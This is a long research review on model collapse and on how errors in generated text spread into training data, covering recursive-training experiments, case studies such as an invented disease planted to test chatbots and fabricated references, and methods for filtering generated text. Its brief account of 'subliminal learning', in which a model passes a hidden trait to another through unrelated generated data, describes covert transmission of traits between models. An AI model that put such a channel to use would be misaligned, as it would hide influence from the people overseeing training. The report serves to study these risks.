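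For their language experiment, they used OPT-125M, a very small model from Meta, and Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64, and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured performance by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34.

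Performance fell when later generations trained on generated text alone, but it is unclear by how much. Shumailov and colleagues put the fall at "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with a starting value of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues, working from a plot in the 2023 version, describe a rise that levelled off 12.5% to 50% above the first model's perplexity. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, but those models also trained for twice as many passes through the data, so the original articles may not fully explain the smaller loss.

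The best-known output began with a passage about medieval church towers. By the ninth generation, the continuation had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. But the first model, trained on real articles, had already described an "18th-century" church that dated from the late 19th century, so the example shows a loss of coherence more clearly than a loss of accuracy.

The software searched for likely continuations instead of choosing words at random, which presumably reduced variety by itself. But every continuation started from a real passage, so some human text always remained in the loop. Discouraging repeated phrases made later models perform even worse, so repetition was not the cause of the decline.

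### Replacing data or adding to it

The main reply came from Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Earlier experiments had usually discarded all existing data after each generation, whereas data on the web remains there after a model is trained. Schaeffer and colleagues later summarised the results as showing that error grows without limit if each generation's data replaces the last, but stays bounded if real and generated data accumulate.

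Linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of inputs, makes the difference easy to calculate. Let E be the expected squared error of the first model, fitted to one batch of real data. In each later round, the current model supplies outcomes for the same inputs, with fresh random noise added. If only the newest batch is kept, each round adds another error of the same size:

error after n rounds = n × E

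If all the batches are kept, the nth fit averages n of them. The noise in the newest batch then moves the estimate by only 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² as much squared error:

error after n rounds = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < E × π²/6

Under accumulation, error never rises by more than 64%, since π²/6 is about 1.64. After 100 rounds, it is 1.63 times the original, compared with 100 times under replacement. Xu and colleagues note that Dey and Donoho (2024) extended the result to a broad family of statistical models.

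The accumulating model's error is bounded but still much higher than it would have been with only real data. After 100 rounds, the model has 100 batches and an error of 1.63E, more than 160 times the E/100 it would have had if every batch were real. The 99 generated batches took computing time and added noise, but they added no new information about the world.

Accumulation also preserves errors. A later model can still learn the right figure from Tarnbeck's annual report, but the thirty pages with the wrong figure, $54.0 million, also remain in the data.

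Replacement can be safe if each dataset is sufficiently larger than the last. Xu and colleagues calculate that when the sample doubles every round, the error in a bell curve's estimated mean never exceeds twice its initial value. Increasing the sample in proportion to the number of rounds is not quite enough to keep the error bounded. But doubling soon becomes impractical, because the twentieth dataset would be about half a million times the size of the first.

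### When a fixed share of the data is wrong

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues respond to the optimists by arguing that mixing in real data doesn't generally remove the harm unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. In *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025), Barzilai and Shamir point out that this result concerns one round of training in which some of the data comes from a source that differs from reality, rather than a loop.

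Suppose a model estimates Tarnbeck's material costs by averaging every page that mentions them. If 90% of pages give the correct figure of $48.0 million and 10% give $54.0 million, its estimate will be $48.6 million. More data normally reduces error, but adding pages with the same mix of figures won't reduce this $0.6 million error.

This is compatible with the accumulation result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, while Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether it can fall as low as real data alone would allow. Error can stop growing and still remain above that level.

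The averaging argument also applies less directly to facts than to quantities. A language model that encounters two conflicting figures doesn't have to average them, and may give the more common one. A small share of false pages might then do no harm, while a majority would do more than an average suggests. General statements like those in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) are therefore too sweeping for the spread of factual errors. The paper states that even a small proportion of generated data can induce collapse and that the result is generally irreversible.

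### Eight meanings of "collapse"

Much of the disagreement comes from the word itself. Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions in use.

| Collapse means that | What is lost |
|---|---|
| Average error rises rapidly and critically | Accuracy |
| Average error is at all higher than with real data alone | Accuracy |
| Average error grows without limit over the generations | Accuracy |
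| The spread of outputs shrinks towards zero | Variety |
| Extra data no longer improves models at the expected rate | Value of more data |
| Distinct kinds of content vanish or blur together | Variety |
| Rare content disappears | Variety |
| Models produce content that real data does not support | Truth or realism |

Two groups read the same graph correctly but drew opposite conclusions because they defined collapse differently. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator on its own pictures of faces and found that its error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because error had stopped rising.

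The definition of collapse can also shift within one paper. In Shumailov and colleagues' bell-curve proof, error grows without limit because the mean drifts from its original value, not because rare values disappear. In their language experiment, perplexity levelled off and the outputs became more typical of the first model. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that this counts as collapse mainly in the sense of unsupported content, since later generations of the model also produced some text that the first model never would have.

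To judge which dangers are likely, Schaeffer and colleagues list five conditions that they think describe how leading developers train new models:

- They use more and more computing power.
- They use more data. Meta's Llama models went from 1.4 trillion tokens to 15 trillion in three versions.
- The quality of the data improves.
- Generated data accumulates alongside real data.
- Real data makes up a falling share of the total.

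Under these conditions, they do not expect average error to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect rare content to disappear, but cannot say how much or how fast. The list is reasonable, although its claim that data quality is improving is partly a forecast that filtering will work. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation paper that the list favours.

A more serious limitation is that the accumulation results concern average error. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how keeping old data affects the other kinds of collapse, such as losing rare facts or producing false ones.

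Developers may also be unable to train on all the accumulated data. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed what developers had published about the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They concluded that training on a sample of old and new data most closely matches real practice. Schaeffer and colleagues report that error seems to stabilise in this case too, but that nobody had proved it. A sample can miss a rare page, as in the first example, but the page remains available to later developers.

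### Conditions for staying accurate

Barzilai and Shamir found conditions under which accumulating data works even as the share of real data approaches zero. They studied maximum likelihood fitting where each round adds n samples from the latest model to all earlier data. The fitted model is very likely to stay close to the truth if n grows as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and it gets closer as n increases.

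The proof assumes that the model's probabilities change smoothly with its parameters and that the model never gives a possible output zero probability. It also assumes that the data contain enough information to determine every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir argue that neural networks mostly meet these assumptions, at least approximately.

They also constructed models for which accumulation fails. In one case, the first fit to real data is excellent, but the second has a substantial chance of being badly wrong, even though all the real data is still in the training set. They built these models to make a mathematical point, and the models don't resemble language models, but they do show that keeping the original data is not enough to guarantee a good fit.

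*How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* seems to contradict Barzilai and Shamir's positive result. It proves for a bell curve that gradually reducing the share of real data mixed into each generation always fails in the long run. The results probably differ because Barzilai and Shamir keep every earlier dataset, so the early, accurate data keeps the estimate from drifting.

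### Models that learn from one another

Most of this theory covers a single model trained on its own output, but the web contains text from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent models as points in a network, with an arrow from one to another if the second trains on the first's output. A source is stable if it never changes, such as a collection of real data or a model its developer no longer updates. They say a model collapses if its error grows without limit relative to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

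They prove that whether a model collapses depends only on the arrows. Suppose three models train only on each other's output. With no stable source, their errors grow without limit. A fourth model that takes most of its data from the real world and the rest from one of these three also collapses, because a fixed share of an error that grows without limit does too. But a model trained entirely on generated text does not collapse if all that text can be traced back to stable sources and none of it to a closed group like the first three.

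Adding one training link between models can determine whether they collapse. In another example, several models train on the output of one that never updates, and none collapses. If that model starts training on the output of one of the others, it stops being a stable source, and every model in the network collapses, including one that also receives real data directly.

These results cover regression and similar statistical methods over an unlimited number of rounds, with a minimum share of data passing along each arrow in every round. Closed groups are probably rare among leading developers, who all have access to large stores of human text. A model can also be stable but inaccurate. If nobody updates it, it could repeat the false Tarnbeck figure forever without counting as collapsed, because its error would never grow.

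Vu and colleagues tested a small network with real language models. In one experiment, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 1B on science questions and another on school mathematics, and trained both on the same set of books. They then updated both for 15 rounds. The table shows each model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the correct text, at the start and end.

| Model and test | Original data only | Half generated by the two models | All generated |
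|---|---|---|---|
| Science model on science | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 2.9 | 2.8 → 3.0 |
| Maths model on maths | 1.2 → 1.2 | 1.2 → 1.3 | 1.2 → 1.9 |
| Science model on maths | 2.0 → 2.5 | 2.0 → 1.4 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Maths model on science | 3.7 → 4.2 | 3.7 → 3.0 | 3.7 → 3.0 |

When half the training data was generated, each model improved at the other's subject and stayed almost as good at its own. Generated text can therefore pass on knowledge as well as mistakes. Some of the benefit may have come from real material, since each model wrote its text by completing prompts from its own original questions. When all the training data was generated, the maths model became much worse at maths.

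The two models' answers to science questions also became more similar when half the training data was generated. On a scale where identical answers score 1, their similarity rose from 0.73 to 0.88, but it fell slightly to 0.70 with original data only. This fits the earlier finding that models converge when given each other's text, although here training on the text changed the models themselves.

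A model may even pass on traits that don't appear in the text it generates. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning", in which researchers gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate data unrelated to owls. A student model trained on that data acquired the same preference, but only if both models had started from the same base model. A preference is not a factual error, so it remains unclear whether false beliefs can spread this way.

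### Code models trained on their own code

Programs offer a clearer test of correctness than prose because researchers can run them. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, had four code models write programs, then trained each on 5,000 of its own, for five rounds. They also tried several ways of filtering the programs. The table gives the share of answers that passed the tests in HumanEval+, a set of programming problems.

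| Model | At the start | After five rounds, no filter | After five rounds, best filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1% | 7.3% | 10.4% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4% | 10.4% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2% | 4.3% | 12.2% |
| Code Llama-7B | 28.7% | 13.4% | 17.1% |

Every model ended well below its starting score, even with the best filter. The model that started strongest lost the most. By the fifth round, only a third of the unfiltered programs that Qwen2.5-Coder trained on could run successfully.

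This is some of the most direct evidence that a training loop can make output wrong as well as dull. But the conditions were harsh, with small models and no human-written code added during the loop. Repeated training on a narrow set of programs might also lower scores, whoever wrote them. The results are weak evidence of what happens when a developer adds some generated code to a large human collection. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* proves that, under certain conditions, a model can prevent collapse by filtering its output by its own confidence.

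### How much of the evidence concerns false statements

The appearance of content that real data doesn't support is the closest of the eight definitions to error propagation. A rise in average error may partly reflect false statements, but perplexity and loss also rise when a model gets worse at predicting style or punctuation. The definitions based on variety fit even less well, since a model can forget rare facts without saying anything false.

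Shumailov and colleagues' evidence for unsupported content is indirect. They found that later generations of models produced some text to which the first model assigned extremely low probability. Much of this text may have been false, but a true sentence in unusual words could also receive a low probability, and a common misconception would receive a high one.

In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a three-stage decline in which facts become less accurate while the writing remains fluent, so that the model is "confidently wrong". Peterson uses "knowledge collapse" differently, to mean a narrowing range of views. Keisha, Wu and colleagues also found that the timing of the decline depended heavily on the format of the instructions, so there is no single number of generations after which accuracy starts to fall.

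If models trained on generated text generally lose factual accuracy before fluency, a developer who checks only whether the output reads well will notice the problem too late. Evidence for that order is still limited. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect generated text in training data, takes this difference between fluency and accuracy as its starting point but cites only one study for it.

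*SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tracks collapse by converting a model's outputs into embeddings and measuring how widely they spread. This can reveal repetitive answers, but a model that gave a hundred different false answers could still score well. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) describes the experimental evidence on whether and how severely collapse happens as fragmented, partly because researchers measure different things.

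The evidence that closed training loops reduce variety is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they spread particular falsehoods. Shumailov, Vu, Song and their colleagues measured the overall quality of each generation but did not track individual claims. A more direct experiment would be to plant a false figure like Tarnbeck's in a realistic mix of human and generated text, vary how many pages repeat it, and count how many later models give it as their answer.

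## Documented cases outside the laboratory

Researchers, librarians and journalists have traced several errors from one page to another and into language models. One of the errors described here was planted as a test, and the others arose on their own. In each case, at least one step was inferred rather than observed.

### A phrase from a bad scan

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the phrase to two articles from the 1950s. When the articles were digitised, "vegetative" in one column was joined to "electron" in the next. The phrase also appeared in two Iranian papers in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate error in translating "scanning electron microscopy", a common technique. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. By April 2025,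 Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing the phrase.

To test whether models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3, released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. These results establish that the phrase got into the models. Snoswell and colleagues inferred that it came through Common Crawl by comparing what they knew of each model's training data. The test is weaker evidence of what users would see, because a model might complete a half-memorised passage with the phrase but never mention it when asked about microscopes.

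The link from models back to new papers is also an inference. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, which would fit authors using models to write, but the paper that first drew attention came out before ChatGPT's release. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* adds that most of the articles found in an early search had authors from Iran, so the same mistranslation could simply have happened again. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates research fraud, suggested that a model may have picked up the phrase from the scan and that a network of fraudulent authors may then have copied the model's text from paper to paper.

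Publishers had retracted one of the papers and corrected at least two by April 2025. Elsevier at first defended the wording in one paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose from bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### Machine translation in a small Wikipedia

Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, and only one or two of them contributed to its edition of Wikipedia over two decades. Other people added text using machine translation. In September 2025, a member of the committee overseeing Wikimedia's language editions accepted a proposal to shut the site. The member wrote in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia* that most articles were short or unintelligible and that translation tools had often produced nonsense that could misrepresent the language.

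This shows that bad machine translations reached a public reference site and stayed there. It is plausible, but unproven here, that translation models then learn from those articles and produce worse Greenlandic. Developers often train on Wikipedia, and there is little other Greenlandic text to outweigh it. But the committee member did not name a model that had learned from the articles or say how many articles were bad. Closing the site prevents new nonsense from appearing there but does not change the copies developers have already downloaded.

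### A disease invented as a test

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, a supposed eye condition caused by blue light from screens, to show students how text reaches language models. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, they published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not gone through peer review) about it in early 2024. By April, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were presenting the disease as real. Some of these answers were to questions that named it, and others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light.

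The preprints contained many warnings, including a statement that the entire paper was made up and acknowledgements thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that when she described only symptoms, chatbots suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions before the invented disease.

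She designed the test around training data, but the answers appeared within about four months of the first posts, which suggests that search was at least partly responsible. That is fast for a training loop but easy for a chatbot that searches the web, as Copilot did through Bing.

Three researchers in India then cited the preprints in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that the journal retracted their paper after the hoax came to light. Nobody has shown whether the researchers found the disease through a chatbot or an ordinary search. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the citation made chatbots present the disease as better established, but she did not describe comparing their answers before and after it. The preprint server has removed both preprints.

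### References to papers that don't exist

Invented references provide the best evidence of scale. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some real titles fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the rise in unmatched titles above the rate before language models came into wide use. By August 2025, this excess was between 0.2% and 0.4% of references in three large collections and 1.9% in a fourth, the social science repository SSRN. Assuming that the trend continued to December, they estimate 146,932 invented references in 2025. Rates were higher in fields where abstracts showed more signs of being written by language models.

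Most of the references that software flags are real, so flagged counts need an earlier rate for comparison. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 939 suspicious references among 5,514 in surveys of AI research. Errors in reading the text explained 78.5% of the 939 and broken links another 16.4%, leaving about 48 apparently invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) started with 464 candidates in computing education papers and confirmed 30 by hand, in 14 papers. At one conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

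Most affected papers contain only a few invented references, but some contain many more. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a surgery paper in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated.

Existing checks catch a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to the preprint server arXiv get past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also tracked 2,241 biology preprints through to journal publication and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. This second figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so peer review as a whole may stop a larger share of invented references than the figure implies.

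An invented reference starts to propagate when somebody else cites it. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes a non-existent education paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar finds a reference in a bibliography but cannot find the work itself, it may still create an entry, which authors may take as proof that the work exists. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to locate the paper, the response incorrectly identified the paper as real and pointed to a page from another journal that had only cited it. A retrieval loop could produce the same kind of false confirmation.

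However, a language model may not have started the error. Some of the papers citing the missing work are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, although these are poor-quality sources and their dates may be wrong. Tay suspects ordinary human mistakes, such as confusing two similar papers or copying from someone else's bibliography.

The count by Zhao and colleagues would probably leave out a reference like this, because they treat a title as real if Google Scholar consistently shows several papers citing it. Their main estimate therefore misses some of the errors that have spread furthest. In a separate check, they found a growing share of references that match no real publication but already appear in other papers. That is evidence of copying, but two authors might also independently get the same invented title by asking the same model for sources.

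*GhostCite* (2026) raises the risk that later models will learn these references in training. Tay thinks this is unlikely because any single false reference makes up a tiny fraction of the training data. The microscopy phrase is a partial counterexample. It was probably still very rare when GPT-3 appeared in 2020, since the known sources were the scans and the two Iranian papers, yet the model had learned it well enough to complete a passage.

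### Chatbots that cite a generated encyclopedia

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that a language model writes and maintains. Other companies' chatbots were soon using it as a source. GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times when *The Guardian* asked it more than a dozen questions, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. It cited Grokipedia on topics including salaries in an Iranian paramilitary force and the life of the historian Richard Evans.

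People would encounter Grokipedia less often than these questions suggest. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* quotes a report in *The Verge* on a much larger count by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Ahrefs found Grokipedia cited in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%. Those responses cited some 95,000 different Grokipedia pages. Google's AI tools, Perplexity and Microsoft had begun to cite it too.

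It is therefore well documented that models use other models' text in their answers, but the citation counts don't show how many answers repeated something false. Grokipedia contains errors, and heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* describes an entry claiming that pornography contributed to the AIDS crisis. But most citations could be to accurate passages. To measure the spread of errors, somebody would have to check a sample of the cited statements against independent sources.

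Errors that readers report may also stay in place. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, published in August 2026, DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia had stopped reviewing edits that April without announcing it.

### How much harm is confirmed

None of these cases is confirmed to have caused widespread harm. Invented references have spread widely, but the documented damage is mostly wasted time and claims that appear better supported than they are. No patient is known to have been harmed because of bixonimania.

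Some individual errors have had more serious consequences. The programmer Simon Willison keeps a list, which includes a trial judge's order that relied on invented court cases and stood until an appeal court intervened in 2025. That year, the consultancy Deloitte agreed to give the Australian government a partial refund for a $440,000 report that contained errors. Deloitte had used generative AI to prepare the report, and a corrected version replaced it after twelve weeks. In 2026, *The New York Times* corrected an article that had presented an AI-written summary of a Canadian politician's views as a quotation. People caught all of these errors, and there is no evidence that any of them misled another model.

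ChatGPT falsely told people that the music service Soundslice could import guitar notation typed as plain text. So many of them tried it that the company built the feature.

Invented references may be harder to undo because there are so many. Topaz, whose team found more than 4,000, said the contamination "does not go away when the AI gets better" (Retraction Watch, *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

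### Who notices

| Error | Time before discovery | Who noticed | Evidence of removal from models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetative electron microscopy | About 5 years after the first Iranian paper | A chemist using a pseudonym | Still in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 in 2025 |
| Greenlandic articles | Unknown | Sole active administrator monitored them | None reported |
| Bixonimania | About 2 years before wide publicity | Its inventor | None reported |
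| Reference with 43 citations | About 6 years, if the dates are right | Users of the social network Bluesky | GPT-5.2 gave inconsistent answers |
| Chatbots citing Grokipedia | About 3 months | Journalists | Not applicable |

Most of these people were not part of any formal check. In another case that Retraction Watch reported, a librarian named Waite could not find some recent articles that a reader had requested. Waite looked up the journal issues where they should have been and found different articles there. Waite also discovered that 12 of the 14 references in the paper that cited them did not exist. A Springer Nature journal had already published the paper.

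These cases fit the idea that errors persist where few people look. Zhao and colleagues found the most invented references in the lowest-ranked tenth of biomedical journals and the fewest in the highest-ranked tenth. Between those extremes, a journal's rank made no consistent difference. Rates of invented references were also higher in papers by one author or a small team, perhaps because fewer colleagues could notice them. But even in a respected journal, few readers open the references. Tay cites a 2003 estimate that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite.

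A published correction can help a chatbot that searches the web. The paid version of ChatGPT sometimes identified Tay's example as fake because it found the Bluesky post. This doesn't show that the model itself had changed, and a different prompt could still produce the wrong answer.

The known cases are probably unrepresentative because they were unusually easy to trace. A nonsense phrase, an invented disease and a missing title are all distinctive enough to search for, but a search for Tarnbeck's "$54.0 million" would mostly return unrelated pages.

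## Whether filtering and verification keep generated errors out of training data

Developers discard much of the web text they collect before training a model on it. Filtering removes gibberish well, but most filters judge how a page is written, so a false figure on a well-written page usually passes. When developers generate data on purpose, they can often check the answers, for example by running a program or verifying a proof. Success with that kind of data is weak evidence that errors can be filtered out of scraped pages, where nobody has recorded which model wrote the text or what the right answer is.

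### How developers filter scraped text

Many developers use a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a method in which a developer trains the classifier to tell a set of good examples from a much larger set of ordinary web pages, uses it to score the ordinary pages, and keeps a chosen percentage with the highest scores. For FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web text, a large language model instead rated sample pages from 0 to 5, and a small model learned to imitate its ratings.

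Developers also remove duplicates. Software splits each page into short overlapping runs of words, and if two pages share most of these runs, it keeps only one page. If thirty sites had printed Tarnbeck's false $54.0 million in the same sentences, the software would keep one page, but it would probably keep all thirty if a model had reworded the report for each site.

Using only crawls from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 avoids nearly all generated text. But a model trained only on those crawls couldn't learn correct information published later, such as Tarnbeck's costs for 2025. The older crawls also contain errors. For example, GPT-3 had already learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by 2020.

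Two other methods label text when a model produces it. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern. In one common design, a secret key picks out a set of words at each step, and the software makes the model slightly more likely to choose from that set. Anyone with the key can then check for the watermark by counting how often those words appear. A provenance record is a signed note, attached to a file, of who made the file and with what tool. Both methods work only if the model's developer adds the label and later users keep it. Rewording weakens a watermark, and pasting text into a new page drops the provenance record, so a page without a label may still contain generated text.

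### Why well-written errors get through

Filters catch most nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) looked for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of meaningless text. A reconstruction of the filters behind FineWeb, a large public training dataset, let through 3.0% of the archived maze pages. Two of the crawls used for the real dataset had captured 36 such pages, and one of them was among the more than 443 million published documents. However, texts that other researchers had designed to corrupt models passed the filters about as often as clean ones.

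Style alone can change a filter's decision. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping the information the same. Average scores rose under all three quality classifiers they tested. After rewriting, 5% to 7% of the pages that had scored 2 or less reached the pass mark of 3. A page with a false claim could pass in the same way, since rewriting can raise the page's score without correcting the claim.

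Some of this bias comes from the ratings the classifiers learned to imitate. Human raters scored 100 pages an average of 0.77 points lower than a large model did. The typical gap is probably smaller, because Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz chose pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

A classifier may also learn to treat generated text as high quality. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the good examples for the classifier that filtered training data for the open model OLMo 2 included machine-written instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. This is a reason to suspect that the classifier favours generated pages, but *Gaperon* tested only how highly it ranked benchmark questions.

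### Filtering a corpus that is 24% generated

Suppose a developer has a million pages, 24% of them generated, the share Visokay and colleagues estimate for the web in August 2026. A detector catches 72% of the generated pages and wrongly flags 4.5% of the human-written ones, which are roughly the rates for Open Pangram on English text.

| | Generated pages | Human pages | Total | Generated share |
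|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 240,000 | 760,000 | 1,000,000 | 24% |
| Removed | 172,800 | 34,200 | 207,000 | 83% |
| Kept | 67,200 | 725,800 | 793,000 | 8.5% |

Filtering reduces the generated share by almost two thirds, but also removes about one human page in 22. It has a much smaller effect on accuracy. If 5% of claims on human pages and 10% on generated pages are false, filtering lowers the overall share of false claims from 6.2% to 5.4%. Most of the remaining errors are on human pages, which a detector of generated text isn't designed to remove.

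Of thirty generated pages with the false Tarnbeck figure, about eight on average would remain after filtering, alongside one annual report with the correct figure. The actual number could easily be none or thirty, because a detector that misses one page from a model will tend to miss similar ones.

The results are worse on pages that are not entirely in English. If 200 of 1,000 pages mixing English with another language were generated and Open Pangram caught 72% of them, it would remove 144 generated pages. At its 28.5% false-positive rate on such pages, it would also remove 228 written by humans. On pages with no English, it catches only 36% of generated pages, so filtering would reduce a generated share of 17% to about 12%, assuming a 4.5% false-positive rate.

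A developer who relied on a detector's test results could also discard more human text than expected. Visokay and colleagues set Open Pangram's threshold to flag 1% of human text in a test collection, but it flagged more than 4% on real English pages.

### Detectors and newer models

Judging a whole site at once reduces these errors. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) describes a system that takes 15 pages of English prose from a site, removes repeated text such as menus, and measures how predictable each page is to a language model. A small classifier then labels the site from the spread of the 15 scores. In tests, the system wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites and missed 1.5% of generated ones. With only one page per site, it missed 15.2%. One of its few false positives was a site that hosts the Bible, probably because that text appears so often in training data that it is very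 predictable to language models.

The system performs much worse on text from newer models. The researchers built seven test sites with each of nine models released in 2026, and the system missed every site from five of those models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. It also missed all 67 sites they made with the website builder Wix in September 2026. The commercial detector Pangram identified all the Wix sites, but using it on 100,000 sites would cost more than $100,000, compared with about $300 for the system.

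Another limitation is that a site needs 15 suitable pages to get a label. Only 9% of the about 1.3 million sites that He and Govindan sampled from Common Crawl had enough. The smallest sites, which may be the only source for an obscure fact, are therefore the least likely to be labeled.

*SynthSentry* instead scores a whole collection of documents. It measures vocabulary range, the frequency of rare phrases and how much three small language models disagree about a text's predictability, then compares the results with older human text. With a simple threshold meant to flag 5% of clean collections, it flagged 21% of the clean encyclopedic, legal and clinical collections. Setting the threshold a better way brought the rate to between 4.4% and 6.7% for all six kinds of text tested. These rates may not hold in practice, because all the clean text except the code came from templates.

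The same paper tested whether removing suspicious text helps a model learn. In a very small collection that was 70% contaminated, a model learned seven or eight of the eight invented facts without filtering, so a filter could improve little. Removing the most suspicious 75% of the collection deleted two or three of the documents that stated the facts, and the model's recall fell.

### Whether newer crawls trained worse models

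A more direct test is to compare models trained on older and newer crawls. The 2024 FineWeb paper did this with small models, each trained on a single crawl, and also counted words and phrases that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve". These became much more common in crawls after ChatGPT's release, but the models trained on those crawls did not perform noticeably worse.

That result is now mostly of historical interest. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 7.0% of .com pages contained generated or edited text in early 2024, and that 29.5% did in August 2026. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) also acknowledges that its evaluations were limited to academic benchmarks, which would not show whether a model had learned a wrong figure about a pump manufacturer. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on crawls from 2025 or 2026.

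The lack of harm may be partly because people choose what to publish. Yarin Gal, a co-author of the 2024 *Nature* paper on model collapse, told Communications of the ACM that people leave out chatbot answers that are false or make no sense. This selection is probably weaker on sites that publish in bulk. The researchers He and Govindan found 18 mostly generated sites that shared one advertising account and had more than 290,000 posts in total.

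### Synthetic data made and checked on purpose

A developer who generates training data on purpose controls the questions, knows which model wrote each answer and can reject answers before anyone trains on them. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's software for this. To make database queries, for example, the software picks a database structure, has one model write a request and another write the query, then checks the query's syntax and has a model score it. It keeps records that fail in a separate file, with the reasons they failed.

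Checking generated answers before training on them can greatly improve the resulting model. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model produced 10 million answers to arithmetic tasks, 50 times the size of its own training set. A new model trained on all of them did worse than the first. When a perfect verifier selected the answers, accuracy nearly doubled. An imperfect verifier also helped, and the new model outperformed the first once verifier quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where random selection scores 0.5 and perfect selection scores 1.

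Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied what happens when this process repeats. In their mathematical model, the verifier accepts an answer if it is close enough to what the verifier's own estimate predicts. With enough accepted answers,

distance from the verifier's estimate after k rounds ≤ ρᵏ × starting distance

where ρ is a number below 1. Suppose that the verifier puts Tarnbeck's costs at $49.0 million, the true figure is $48.0 million, and ρ is 0.5. A model that starts at $54.0 million moves to $51.5 million, then $50.25 million, and ends up $1.0 million off instead of $6.0 million. But a model that starts at $48.2 million also moves towards $49.0 million, so its error grows from $0.2 million to $1.0 million. A biased verifier can therefore improve a poor model and make a good one worse.

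Their experiments fit this account. An image generator that started with 500 handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when a verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept only the most realistic 10% of its output. Its quality came close to that of a generator trained on all 60,000 images. With weaker verifiers, quality stopped improving early or declined. The strong verifier also tended to reject the kinds of digits that were harder to generate, which reduces variety.

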